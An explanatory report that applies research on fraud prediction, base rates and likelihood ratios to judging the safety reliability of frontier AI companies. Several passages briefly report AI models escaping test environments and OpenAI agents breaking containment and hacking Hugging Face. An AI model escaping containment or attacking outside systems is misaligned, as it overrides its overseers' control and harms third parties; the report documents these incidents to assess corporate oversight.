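# Leading Indicators of Organizational Failure Applied to Frontier AI Companies

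## What a warning sign is and what outsiders want to know about AI companies

A leading indicator of organizational failure is an observable sign, present before a company fails, that it is more likely to fail. Researchers in accounting, finance and management have looked for such signs for decades, mostly by studying companies that committed fraud or went bankrupt and asking what an observer could have noticed beforehand. Examples include a founder nobody could overrule, a board that rarely objected, and growth that outpaced the company's controls. Many sound companies have these features too, so a sign is useful only if it is more common among companies that later fail than among those that don't.

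Outsiders have a pressing reason to want warning signs about frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they have to judge these companies without seeing most of the work they would want to inspect. A regulator deciding how closely to watch OpenAI has to judge its safety reliability, meaning how far anyone can count on it to find, disclose and act on dangers from its models, including when that costs money or causes delays. A hospital choosing a supplier, an investor, a journalist, or an engineer weighing a job offer has to make the same kind of judgment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments rest on public information and publicly available products. That material rarely shows under what conditions a company ran a safety test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.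 Some assessors get inside access, usually under private contracts, but the developer can then influence the timing, scope and publication of what they find. A company may also use a dangerous system only internally, where testing the public product would not reveal it.

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors with deep access to fill the gap. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

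Outsiders also had less information about AI companies in 2025 than the year before, by at least one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. Some of that drop may come from changes to the index's questions and to the set of companies it scored, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to publish. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Amazon were in a middle group that averaged 36. A low score is not proof of danger, because the index measures disclosure and not safety.

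### Fraud, collapse and unsafe conduct

People who worry that an AI company "might be the next Enron" are often running three different outcomes together.

Fraud is deliberate deception, especially of investors. Because intent is hard to prove, researchers often study misstatements instead, which are materially false figures in a company's accounts, whether deliberate or not. Financial collapse means the company can no longer pay its debts or raise new money. Unsafe conduct means it fails to find, disclose or act on a danger from its products. An AI company might do this by releasing a model over its own testers' objections or keeping quiet about an incident.

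Fraud, financial collapse and the release of a dangerous model are separate outcomes, although cases like Enron and the German payments company Wirecard, which suffered both fraud and collapse, can make them look like one. Tyco survived even though its chief executive committed fraud on a huge scale. An AI developer with honest books and careful testing could go bankrupt because the bills for its data centers fell due before the revenue arrived. A very profitable developer could release a dangerous model while its auditors and lenders found nothing wrong with its accounts.

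That last case is the one most people asking about AI companies care about, and the research covers it least. Schnatterly, Gangloff and Tuschke (2018), in *CEO Wrongdoing*, searched for studies of what leads chief executives into misconduct of any kind, from fraud and other crimes to legal acts that are widely seen as wrong. They found 54 that met their criteria, and most of that literature concerned misstated accounts. Someone therefore has to check whether a sign with a strong record of predicting fraud is also informative about safety.

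### The fraud triangle

Auditors sort the causes of fraud using the fraud triangle, which is based on the criminologist Donald Cressey's work in the early 1950s. US auditors of listed companies must apply the version in *AS 2401*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Three conditions are generally present when fraud occurs: someone has an incentive or is under pressure, they have an opportunity (for example, because controls are missing or managers can override them), and those involved can rationalize the act. Schnatterly and colleagues summarize these conditions as "have to", "can" and "it's okay". Wrongdoing is more likely when all three hold than when only one does.

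Valuation and growth belong under pressure. Schnatterly and colleagues cite evidence linking misconduct to poor performance relative to peers, but they also cite studies in which high performers misbehave. Success can create pressure because each good result raises what shareholders expect of the next one. Stock options add to that pressure because executives who hold them profit directly from an inflated share price.

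Founder control and weak boards belong under opportunity. A chief executive who has a large stake or also runs the board can ignore objections. Knowing far more than one's supervisors gives nearly as much opportunity, and studies find more accounting fraud at complicated companies, where supervisors see less. This is a concern at AI developers because few directors anywhere could check a claim about a model's behavior themselves.

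The leader's own conduct belongs, loosely, under rationalization. Researchers can't observe the excuses people make to themselves, so they use proxies such as a legal record or an extravagant private life. This classification is debatable. Bloomberg Tax's *Auditors need to identify and respond to financial statement fraud* puts lavish spending under pressure, because an employee living beyond a known income may need money, and it urges auditors to be careful with the sign. That interpretation makes little sense for a founder with billions in stock. If such a person's spending is a sign of anything, it is more likely a sign of their attitude toward limits.

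The fraud triangle partly fits safety. Pressure clearly applies, since Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams facing internal pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a release can go out on time. Rationalization may be even easier than in accounting, because an executive who believes a more careless rival will otherwise get there first has a better excuse than someone faking an inventory count. But the triangle only covers cases where somebody knows they are crossing a line, so it doesn't help when a team misjudges its own model in good faith.

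### How researchers test a sign

Suppose researchers ask whether it is a warning sign when the chief executive also chairs the board, whose job is to supervise the chief executive. They could study this in several ways. The question and the figures here are both invented.

In a matched-sample study, a researcher might collect 50 companies that drew an enforcement release, which is a notice from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) of action over accounting misconduct. The researcher pairs each one with a company of the same industry, size and year that drew none, then looks back to the year before the trouble began and finds that 25 of the 50 failed companies had combined the two jobs, against 20 of the 50 partners. This method makes rare events easier to study, but the evidence is weak because, with so few companies, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five. The study also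 cannot show how likely a company with the sign is to fail, because the researcher chose a sample in which half the companies had failed. Estimating that likelihood requires a base rate, the share of all comparable companies that fail. Some of the partners may also have committed misconduct without being caught.

A large regression takes in everyone. Suppose it covers 5,000 companies for ten years, or 50,000 company-years, and marks each one according to whether the SEC later acted over that year's accounts. It did so in 300 of the 20,000 company-years with a combined role (1.5%) and in 300 of the 30,000 without (1.0%). Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that wide in a sample so big. The researcher then estimates an equation such as

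log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × combined role + c × growth + d × size

where p is the probability of failure and b captures how much the combined role matters when growth and size stay the same. Say b comes out at 0.18. Since e^0.18 is about 1.2, combining the jobs goes with odds of failure about a fifth higher, where the raw comparison suggested half. The rest was growth: in this imaginary market, fast-growing companies combine the jobs more often and also misstate their accounts more often. The correction reaches only what someone measured. If bold founders both insist on the chair and push the accounts, and no column in the data records boldness, then b soaks it up.

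A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an outside event that changed the sign for some companies but not others. Suppose one stock exchange orders its companies to split the jobs while a rival exchange does nothing. Among companies that had combined them, the failure rate falls from 1.5% to 1.1% on the first exchange and from 1.5% to 1.4% on the second. The extra fall of 0.3 percentage points is the estimated effect of the split. This estimate is valid only if the failure rates of both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and a tough new inspector at one exchange would be enough to make that assumption false.

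A sign can help an outsider predict failure without causing it, so the regression might be enough for prediction alone. Causation starts to matter once companies know that people are watching. If the combined role merely tends to occur alongside bold founders, a company can split the jobs to please its critics and keep the same founder.

*The link between corporate governance and corporate financial misconduct* (Velte, 2021) reviews 98 studies of company records and reports that many were inconclusive. This is partly because most of the studies count restatements as failures. In a restatement, a company corrects accounts it has already published, sometimes because of an honest mistake.

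### Boards, votes and corporate forms

Much of this research concerns boards. The board of directors hires, pays and can fire the chief executive. Its audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. An independent director is a board member with no job at the company and no significant business tie to it. Researchers call it "duality" when the chief executive also chairs the board.

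Shareholders elect the board, but their votes may not be proportional to the shares they own. Some companies issue one class of shares with one vote each and another, for insiders, with ten. If a founder owns 15% of such a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has 150 votes for every 85 held by the others, or about 64% of the total. Founder control is the power of founders to decide shareholder votes or to dominate the board. A board can consist entirely of independent directors and still have little power to refuse the founder if its members owe their seats to that founder.

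AI companies also use some less common legal structures. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three developers. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, then became a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and also has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lévesque concludes that all three settle conflicts in favor of financial interest. That is a harsh reading, and testing it requires looking at who can overrule whom, because a company's legal form is little evidence either way.

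### What outsiders can read

The public record on AI companies is bigger than complaints about secrecy suggest, though much of it comes from the companies themselves.

| Record | What an outsider can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Audited accounts, ownership, voting power, executive pay, major lawsuits | Companies write them for investors, so safety appears mostly as a business risk |
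| Charters and bylaws | Stated purpose, share classes, who appoints directors | They set out powers, and people may never use those powers |
| Safety frameworks | Which dangers a company promises to test for, and what it will do if it finds them | The company can rewrite its own promises |
| Model reports (often called system cards) | Test results for a particular model | The company usually picks the tests and the wording |
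| Court records | Internal messages, testimony under oath | Each side selects what helps it, and the material can arrive years late |
| Staff statements | Accounts of decisions that no document records | People who leave may hold grudges, and people who stay may hold shares |

Lawsuits are becoming a richer source of information about AI companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. A court has yet to rule on those claims, but such a case can make internal documents public if it goes far enough.

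Securities filings change the most when a company goes public. A company that wants to list in the United States sends the SEC a registration statement, Form S-1, and may keep early drafts confidential, as Anthropic did in mid-2026. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it must publish the form and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Until then, outsiders get only fragments from other companies' filings, though there can be many. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026. By November, Anthropic's own prospectus was public. It showed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue over nine months, as Lévesque notes.

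Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had listed in June. OpenAI has also filed a confidential draft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since postponed the listing to 2027. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes him calling this an "ill-advised moment to go public", and *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he gave concerns about AI safety as the reason. The postponement means outsiders will wait longer to read OpenAI's filing.

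Listing on a stock exchange gives outsiders more to read, but it also exposes executives to pressure from analysts, which gives them a new reason to slant what they write. Albergotti (2026), in *The real reason not to IPO*, recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic were once essentially research laboratories, without revenue models or Wall Street analysts. Schnatterly and colleagues cite evidence that both "buy" and "sell" recommendations put pressure on executives, and that only a "hold" recommendation largely spares them.

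The records are uneven across companies too. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba have published accounts for years, but these cover whole conglomerates, so readers can't pick out the budget of an AI safety team. The same is true of xAI within SpaceX. DeepSeek is private and publishes little beyond its models and technical papers. Anyone who judges companies by counting the bad news about each will tend to give the worst rating to the one that had to disclose the most.

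## Define the failure and estimate how often it happens

An estimate of a company's risk of failure starts from the base rate, and warning signs move it up or down. If one company in 300 fails in a given year, most of the companies that even a good warning sign flags will be sound, because sound companies are so much more common. Accounting research illustrates this best because it has hundreds of documented failures and a formula that researchers have applied to more than 130,000 sets of annual accounts.

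### The F-score and Enron

Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, worked through the 2,190 enforcement releases that the SEC issued between 1982 and 2005 and found 676 companies that had misstated at least one quarterly or annual report. They then compared the years in which companies overstated their earnings with all the other company-years in a large database of US accounts. The simplest version of their model needs seven numbers, all of which come from published accounts:

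predicted value = −7.893 + 0.790 × accruals + 2.518 × change in receivables + 1.191 × change in inventory + 1.979 × soft assets + 0.171 × change in cash sales − 0.932 × change in return on assets + 1.029 × issuance

Accruals are, roughly, profits that a company has booked but not yet received in cash. Receivables are what customers owe, and they tend to grow when a company invents sales, because no customer pays for them. Soft assets are the share of assets that are neither cash nor property, plant and equipment. The value of these assets depends more on managers' assumptions, which leaves more room to cheat. Issuance is 1 if the company sold shares or debt that year and 0 if it didn't.

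The formula p = e^v / (1 + e^v) then converts the predicted value v into a probability. The F-score is p divided by the base rate, which here is 0.37% (494 misstating company-years out of 133,461). A company with an F-score of 1 is therefore as likely as the average company to have misstated its accounts.

Dechow and colleagues apply their formula to Enron in 2000, the year before it collapsed. Enron's receivables had grown by an amount equal to 17.6% of its assets, its cash sales had risen 133%, 80% of its assets were soft, and it had issued securities. The formula gives −4.575, which converts to a 1.02% probability of misstatement, or 2.76 times the base rate of 0.37%.

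An analyst using this formula in early 2001 would have estimated that Enron was nearly three times as likely as the average company to be misstating its accounts, but would still have put the odds at about 97 to 1 against it. Enron looked riskier than most companies, but many honest companies looked much the same. Nearly four-fifths of the amount by which Enron's predicted value exceeded the floor of −7.893 came from its soft assets and its issuance of securities, and more than 80% of the companies in the sample issued securities in any given year.

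### Why most flags are wrong

Two error rates describe how well a sign works. Sensitivity is the share of failing companies that the sign flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound companies that it flags. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the sign should shift a judgment. The rule is simple if probabilities are written as odds:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

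At a cutoff of 1, Dechow and colleagues flag 339 of the 494 company-years with misstatements, a sensitivity of 68.6%. They also flag 48,282 of the other 132,967 company-years, a false positive rate of 36.3%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9. Of the 48,621 flagged company-years, 0.7% had misstatements.

Raising the cutoff to 2.45, which Dechow and colleagues label "high risk", lowers the false positive rate to 5% and doubles the likelihood ratio to about 3.8. But sensitivity drops to 18.8%, so the model misses about four in five misstatements, and still only about 1.4% of its flags are correct.

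A flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 can still be useful if following it up takes little money or effort. Dechow and colleagues assume that an investigation costs $1 and always finds a misstatement if there is one. Checking every company with a score above 1 then costs $48,621 and finds 339 misstatements, or $143 for each. An auditor who stands to lose more than $143 from each missed case should pay for the checks. Similarly, for someone watching AI companies, a weak sign can justify reading the next model report more carefully or asking the company a question, but not making a public accusation.

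The researchers first tested their formula on the same data they used to build it, which could overstate how well it predicts. To check, they built a fuller version, including stock returns, on the years up to 1998 and applied it to 1999–2002. It flagged 79 of 107 misstating company-years and 6,778 of 17,676 others, again a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Companies that misstated their accounts had average scores of about 1.5 in the three years beforehand, so the score works as a leading indicator, though a weak one.

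The F-score includes nothing about founders or boards, because Dechow and colleagues left out governance data that existed only for limited samples. It is still a useful benchmark for judging warning signs that involve them. With decades of data and a well-defined failure, a flag from a good statistical model roughly doubles the odds of failure at one cutoff and almost quadruples them at another. A claim that a single fact about a chief executive raises the odds much more than that needs strong evidence.

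### How much fraud nobody finds

The 0.37% figure includes only misstatements that the SEC found and acted on, so the true rate is higher. This detection bias, which arises because researchers see only the misconduct that somebody caught, affects the warning signs as well as the base rate. Dechow and colleagues note that the SEC has a limited budget and may prefer cases where the share price collapsed afterward, since those investors' losses are easy to identify. If so, a soaring valuation may partly predict who gets investigated.

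*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed US companies. It collapsed after Enron's accounts unraveled in late 2001, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to examine these companies closely, as did journalists and short sellers, the investors who profit when a share price falls. The clients had no warning, so they couldn't have cleaned up their accounts in advance.

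The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud came to light at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the others. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and all of it came to light at the former Andersen clients, then 6% of the other companies must also have been committing fraud, and two-thirds of those frauds stayed hidden.

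The real results depended on what they counted. The estimated share of cases that come to light in normal times was:

- 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed
- 34% for restatements that went beyond clerical errors
- 47% for securities fraud in general
- 52% for misconduct that led to an enforcement release

The best estimate in "How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" is that 33% of frauds come to light, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. This estimate pools auditor-exposed frauds and restatements because a new auditor is most likely to find those. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 implies that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

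This estimate depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. The evidence for this is decent, despite the firm's reputation. Before the scandal, 32% of Andersen's clients had an F-score above 1.4, compared with 41% of other companies, and the two groups showed no significant difference in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. The second assumption is that every hidden fraud at Andersen's clients came out. This is almost certainly false, and if some fraud stayed hidden, the true rate is above 10%.

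The auditor-exposed measure is weaker because it rests on 21 frauds, and leaving out communications and transport companies moves its estimate from 29% to 59%. The restatement measure rests on 168 cases, and its estimate barely changes when those companies are left out. The last step is also weak because the researchers apply a detection rate measured on accounting problems to securities fraud of every kind. Using the 47% detection rate measured for securities fraud lowers the result from 10% of companies a year to about 7%.

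"Fraud" is also a loose word here, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. The cases are allegations that companies settled, so no court established intent. Some involve no false accounts. In one, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not telling them that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. This breadth is useful for AI safety, where a company that keeps quiet about a known problem is closer to the failure that matters than one that falsifies an invoice.

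Other estimates vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which 169 finance chiefs estimated that 18% of companies misrepresent their performance, and a statistical model that estimates that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts. Soltes (2019), in *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, examined the internal records of several large multinationals and found more than two confirmed cases of misconduct per company per week. Public enforcement records would have suggested one case every four years and four months, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. At two a week, there would be about 450 cases in that period. If "failure" means any misconduct by anyone, every large company fails all the time, and no indicator can be used to distinguish between them.

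### The same flag from a higher starting point

If 1,000 of 10,000 companies are committing fraud, in line with the 10% estimate, an F-score cutoff of 1 flags 686 of the guilty companies and 3,268 of the innocent ones, so about 17% of flags are right. A cutoff of 2.45 flags 188 guilty companies and 451 innocent ones, so about 29% are right. These percentages differ from the earlier ones only because the base rate has changed.

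| F-score cutoff | Likelihood ratio | Flags that are right, base rate 0.37% | Flags that are right, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.9 | 0.7% | 17% |
| 1.85 | 3.3 | 1.2% | 27% |
| 2.45 | 3.8 | 1.4% | 29% |

The last column may be inaccurate because Dechow and colleagues measured sensitivity on companies the SEC caught, while the 10% includes companies nobody caught, and the likelihood ratio may differ between the two groups. Two extreme cases show roughly how much this matters at the cutoff of 1, assuming that a third of frauds are discovered.

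If the hidden frauds have the same F-scores as the exposed ones, then some of the companies counted as false positives were actually frauds. The true false positive rate is then about 34%, the likelihood ratio rises slightly to 2.0, and a flagged company has about an 18% chance of being a fraud. If instead the hidden frauds have accounts that look just like honest ones, the formula flags only about 47% of all frauds. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1.3, and a flagged company's chance of being a fraud falls to 13%, only slightly above the 10% chance before applying the formula. The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, and the pessimistic one is easy to believe, since people who are good at deceiving the SEC may well be good at producing accounts that the formula doesn't flag.

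The F-score and the 10% figure also cover different things. The F-score predicts enforcement over misstated earnings, while the 10% includes cases like Sotheby's, which no accounting ratio would detect. Both problems get worse when someone applies an accounting ratio to AI safety.

### What should count as a safety failure

Nobody has a list of failures for AI companies like the SEC's, so an outsider first has to decide what counts as a failure. A usable definition has to be based on events that outsiders can observe and date, and it has to apply in the same way to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers.

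A failure should be defined by what a company does once it knows of a danger, because that is what safety reliability is about. Dangerous incidents, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, would make a poor definition because they happen to nearly every company. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers recent incidents involving OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Incidents therefore can't separate reliable companies from unreliable ones, and counting them would also penalize the companies that test and disclose the most.

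Four kinds of event seem to fit.

| Failure | It counts when | How an outsider can date it |
|---|---|---|
| Late disclosure | The company knew of a serious incident and told neither the authorities nor the public within 15 days | Company notices, the victim's account, court records |
| Broken commitment | The company did something that its own published policy ruled out at the time | Archived versions of the policy |
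| Release without promised tests | Customers got the model before the company finished tests it had promised to run first | Release date against the date of the model report |
| Retaliation | The company punished someone for raising a safety concern | Findings by a court or agency, internal documents, an admission |

An event could reasonably be called "serious" if a model or a security breach harmed somebody outside the company, or if the company lost control of a model. An event that fits two rows should still count once.

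The 15 days come from California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The deadline is worth borrowing, and applying it to every developer, whatever local law requires, keeps the comparison fair. But the law's threshold for what to report is too high. After OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the state said the event fell below the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An AI system attacking another company is the central case that a definition of failure should cover.

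Broken commitments are the closest match to accounting misstatements. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its own safety framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Rulings under that clause could eventually provide a public record of confirmed cases, as enforcement releases do for accounting. Until then, outsiders have to compare companies' promises with their conduct, and many promises are too vague to check.

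Falling short on a safety commitment should count as a failure only if the commitment was specific enough to break. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses public information to score companies on the safety promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, while Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60%. No company scored 100%, so every company would have failed if any shortfall counted as a broken commitment. But the wording was often vague and the White House set up no way of checking compliance, so a low score might mean a broken promise or just a lack of published evidence.

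Promised tests are easier to check. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* explains that before releasing a frontier model in California, a developer must publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. An outsider can compare the report's publication date with the model's release date. This shows whether the company published its results on time, but not whether the tests were any good.

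Retaliation is the hardest to observe. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects, so legal protection is a poor guide to what counts as retaliation. Punishing an engineer whom the statute leaves out should count too, because an outsider learns just as much about the company from it.

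The list still has two problems. First, a company that publishes no safety policy can't break one, so the second and third rows favor the most secretive developers. The least bad fix is to record "no commitment made" separately and never treat it as a clean record. The second problem is how to count disputed cases. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Fraud researchers face the same difficulty because companies usually settle without admitting or denying anything, and the researchers mostly count settled cases as alleged misconduct. With so few cases at AI companies, it makes more sense to keep two tallies, one of established failures and one that adds credible allegations.

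### Why nobody can fit a model to six companies

Dechow and colleagues had 494 company-years with misstatements to estimate the weights on seven variables, or about 70 per variable. Six frontier AI companies over five years give 30 company-years in total, and only a few of those would contain a failure.

Suppose two of the six companies have failed, and someone tests signs that each apply to exactly two companies. There are 15 ways to pick two of the six companies, so a meaningless sign has a 1 in 15 chance of matching the two failures perfectly. Anyone who tests 30 such signs should expect two perfect matches by luck, and has about a seven in eight chance of finding at least one. A journalist who asks what two troubled AI companies have in common is doing the same kind of search, without counting how many signs they considered.

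Even the base rate can't be estimated reliably. Three failures in 30 company-years would suggest a rate of 10% a year, but the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 27%. If there were no failures in those 30 company-years, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Both calculations also require the company-years to be independent, and they aren't, because the companies hire each other's staff, copy each other's policies and respond to the same competitors.

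Uneven scrutiny also makes companies harder to compare. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes OpenAI revealing more rogue agent activity while investigators were pressing it for details. This resembles what happened to Andersen's clients, where closer scrutiny turned up more problems. But the Andersen case is better evidence of what scrutiny does, because those clients came under suspicion over another company's scandal, whereas California opened its investigation of OpenAI after an incident involving OpenAI's own agents. If a rival reports fewer incidents than OpenAI, an outsider can't tell how much of the difference comes from conduct and how much from subpoenas.

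### What a reasoned base rate could rest on

Without a measured rate, the alternative is to reason from neighboring evidence and be open about how wide the range is.

Dyck and colleagues' estimate of 10% is probably the best starting point, because it covers large companies, includes hidden cases, and counts concealment as well as false accounts. Several things suggest a higher rate for AI developers. The list above includes four kinds of failure, and companies have had little practice following the new rules. Dangerous incidents are also frequent, and each one is an opportunity to disclose late. However, the rate could be lower because the list is limited to serious events and frontier developers get far more attention than the average large company, which may deter some misconduct.

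Roughly 10% to 30% seems a sensible starting range for the chance that a company has at least one serious failure of the four kinds in a given year, including failures nobody finds. This is a judgment, and someone who thinks most late disclosures never become public could defend a higher figure. The starting figure should be the same for every company. An observer who gives xAI 30% and Anthropic 10% before looking at any signs is already relying on an impression of the companies, and will count that impression again when assessing the signs.

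By January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual reports on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must begin publishing summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The incident reports will be anonymized, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the individual filings from public records requests. The public may therefore learn how many such incidents the whole industry reported, which would help estimate the base rate, but not which companies reported them.

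Those figures will also leave out whatever falls below the legal threshold. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California still has to decide which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. The governor's November 2026 proposals would widen incident reporting. If that happens, the count will jump for reasons unrelated to safety. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so there may eventually be several counts to compare.

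The base rate matters about as much as the warning sign. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 raises the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 17%, or from 30% to 45%. Raising a 10% chance to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 9, more than twice the F-score's ratio at its strict cutoff. Starting from 30%, it takes a ratio of about 2.3. Two people can therefore agree on how much a sign should count and still disagree about whether to trust the company, because they started from different base rates.

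## Check whether signs of fraud are also signs of unsafe conduct

Companies with a high F-score have roughly double the odds of having misstated their accounts, but the score was not designed to detect unsafe products. A sign that predicts fraud well could be useless for predicting whether an AI company will respond to a danger.

Some researchers check whether companies that break financial rules also break safety rules. Others check whether the pressures associated with fraud, such as debt and earnings targets, also come before injuries, crashes and product recalls.

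### Companies that break both kinds of rule

*Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* covers 6,297 companies from 2000 to 2019. It compares years in which a regulator penalized a company for non-financial misconduct with similar company-years without a penalty. About 22% of the sample later restated their accounts. A penalty from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was associated with an increase of about five percentage points in the likelihood of a restatement.

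Someone judging safety needs to use this result in reverse, to infer safety violations from restated accounts. If about 27% of the penalized companies later restated their accounts, against 22% of the others, a restatement is evidence of safety violations with a likelihood ratio of 27/22, or about 1.2. That would raise a 10% chance of violations to 12%. Deliberate fraud might be a stronger sign, because many restatements correct honest mistakes. But these restatements came after the penalties, so an outsider couldn't have used them as a warning, although the faulty accounts may already have been public.

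Most of the earlier studies reviewed in the same paper had similar findings. Kedia and colleagues (2017) found that violations of product safety, worker safety and other rules predicted later financial fraud. Altamuro and colleagues (2022) found more restatements at drug companies that had failed safety inspections. However, Chang and colleagues (2021) found no link between weak operational controls and restatements in Taiwan.

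How long an accounting scandal remains a useful warning of unsafe conduct depends on why the two go together. If both come from a bad company culture, the scandal is still informative years later, but if both are responses to the same temporary pressure, it stops being informative once the pressure lifts. Raghunandan tested these explanations by looking at timing, as described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (2019). A company about to miss a profit target might inflate its earnings and put off maintenance in the same year, but it would gain nothing by putting off maintenance a year later. Violations that save money quickly clustered in the same year as financial misconduct, not in the years before or after. Raghunandan concludes that incentives explain the link better than culture does.

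This is hard to reconcile with the finding that penalties predict restatements years ahead, which seems to reflect a more lasting trait. Delays may explain some of the difference, since a fine can come long after the violation and a restatement long after the false accounts. If Raghunandan is right, the pressure on an AI company today should be given more weight than a scandal under its previous management.

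Companies can also shift from one kind of misconduct to another. Raghunandan found in *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* that companies caught underpaying their workers became more likely to turn to financial misconduct. A clean record in one area is therefore weak evidence of good conduct in the other.

Poor internal information may also cause both inaccurate accounts and unsafe conduct, without any dishonesty. CPA Practice Advisor's *More Rigorous Accounting Leads to Fewer Workplace Injuries, Study Finds* (2022) describes research that found fewer injuries at companies with better internal information, measured partly by accurate earnings forecasts and few restatements due to error. Managers who lack reliable sales figures may also lack reliable information about hazards.

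### Debt, thin profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether the operating margins of 35 large US airlines predicted their accidents the following year, using data from 1957 to 1986. After accounting for factors such as flight length, experience and the general improvement in air safety, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

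The basic estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it harder to explain the result by saying that good managers produce both profits and safety. The effect was clearest at smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect at the largest ones, possibly because regulators watched them more closely or because they could raise money more easily. Alphabet and Meta can also raise money easily, but no AI regulator supervises them as closely as aviation regulators supervise airlines.

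Rose also studied incidents, meaning hazardous events that didn't end in an accident. International flights had 1% to 5% of the incident reports expected for domestic flights, even though they appeared riskier in the accident data. Rose suspected that airlines were failing to report incidents abroad, where regulators were less likely to notice. An AI company could also have few reported incidents because it fails to report those that regulators are unlikely to notice.

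Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, explain why managers might cut safety when money is short. Training and maintenance cost money now, while the benefits come slowly and are hard to demonstrate because serious accidents are rare. They matched government injury records for 2002–2009 to the accounts of 2,251 US companies. When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries were unrelated to later debt, so accidents are unlikely to have caused the borrowing.

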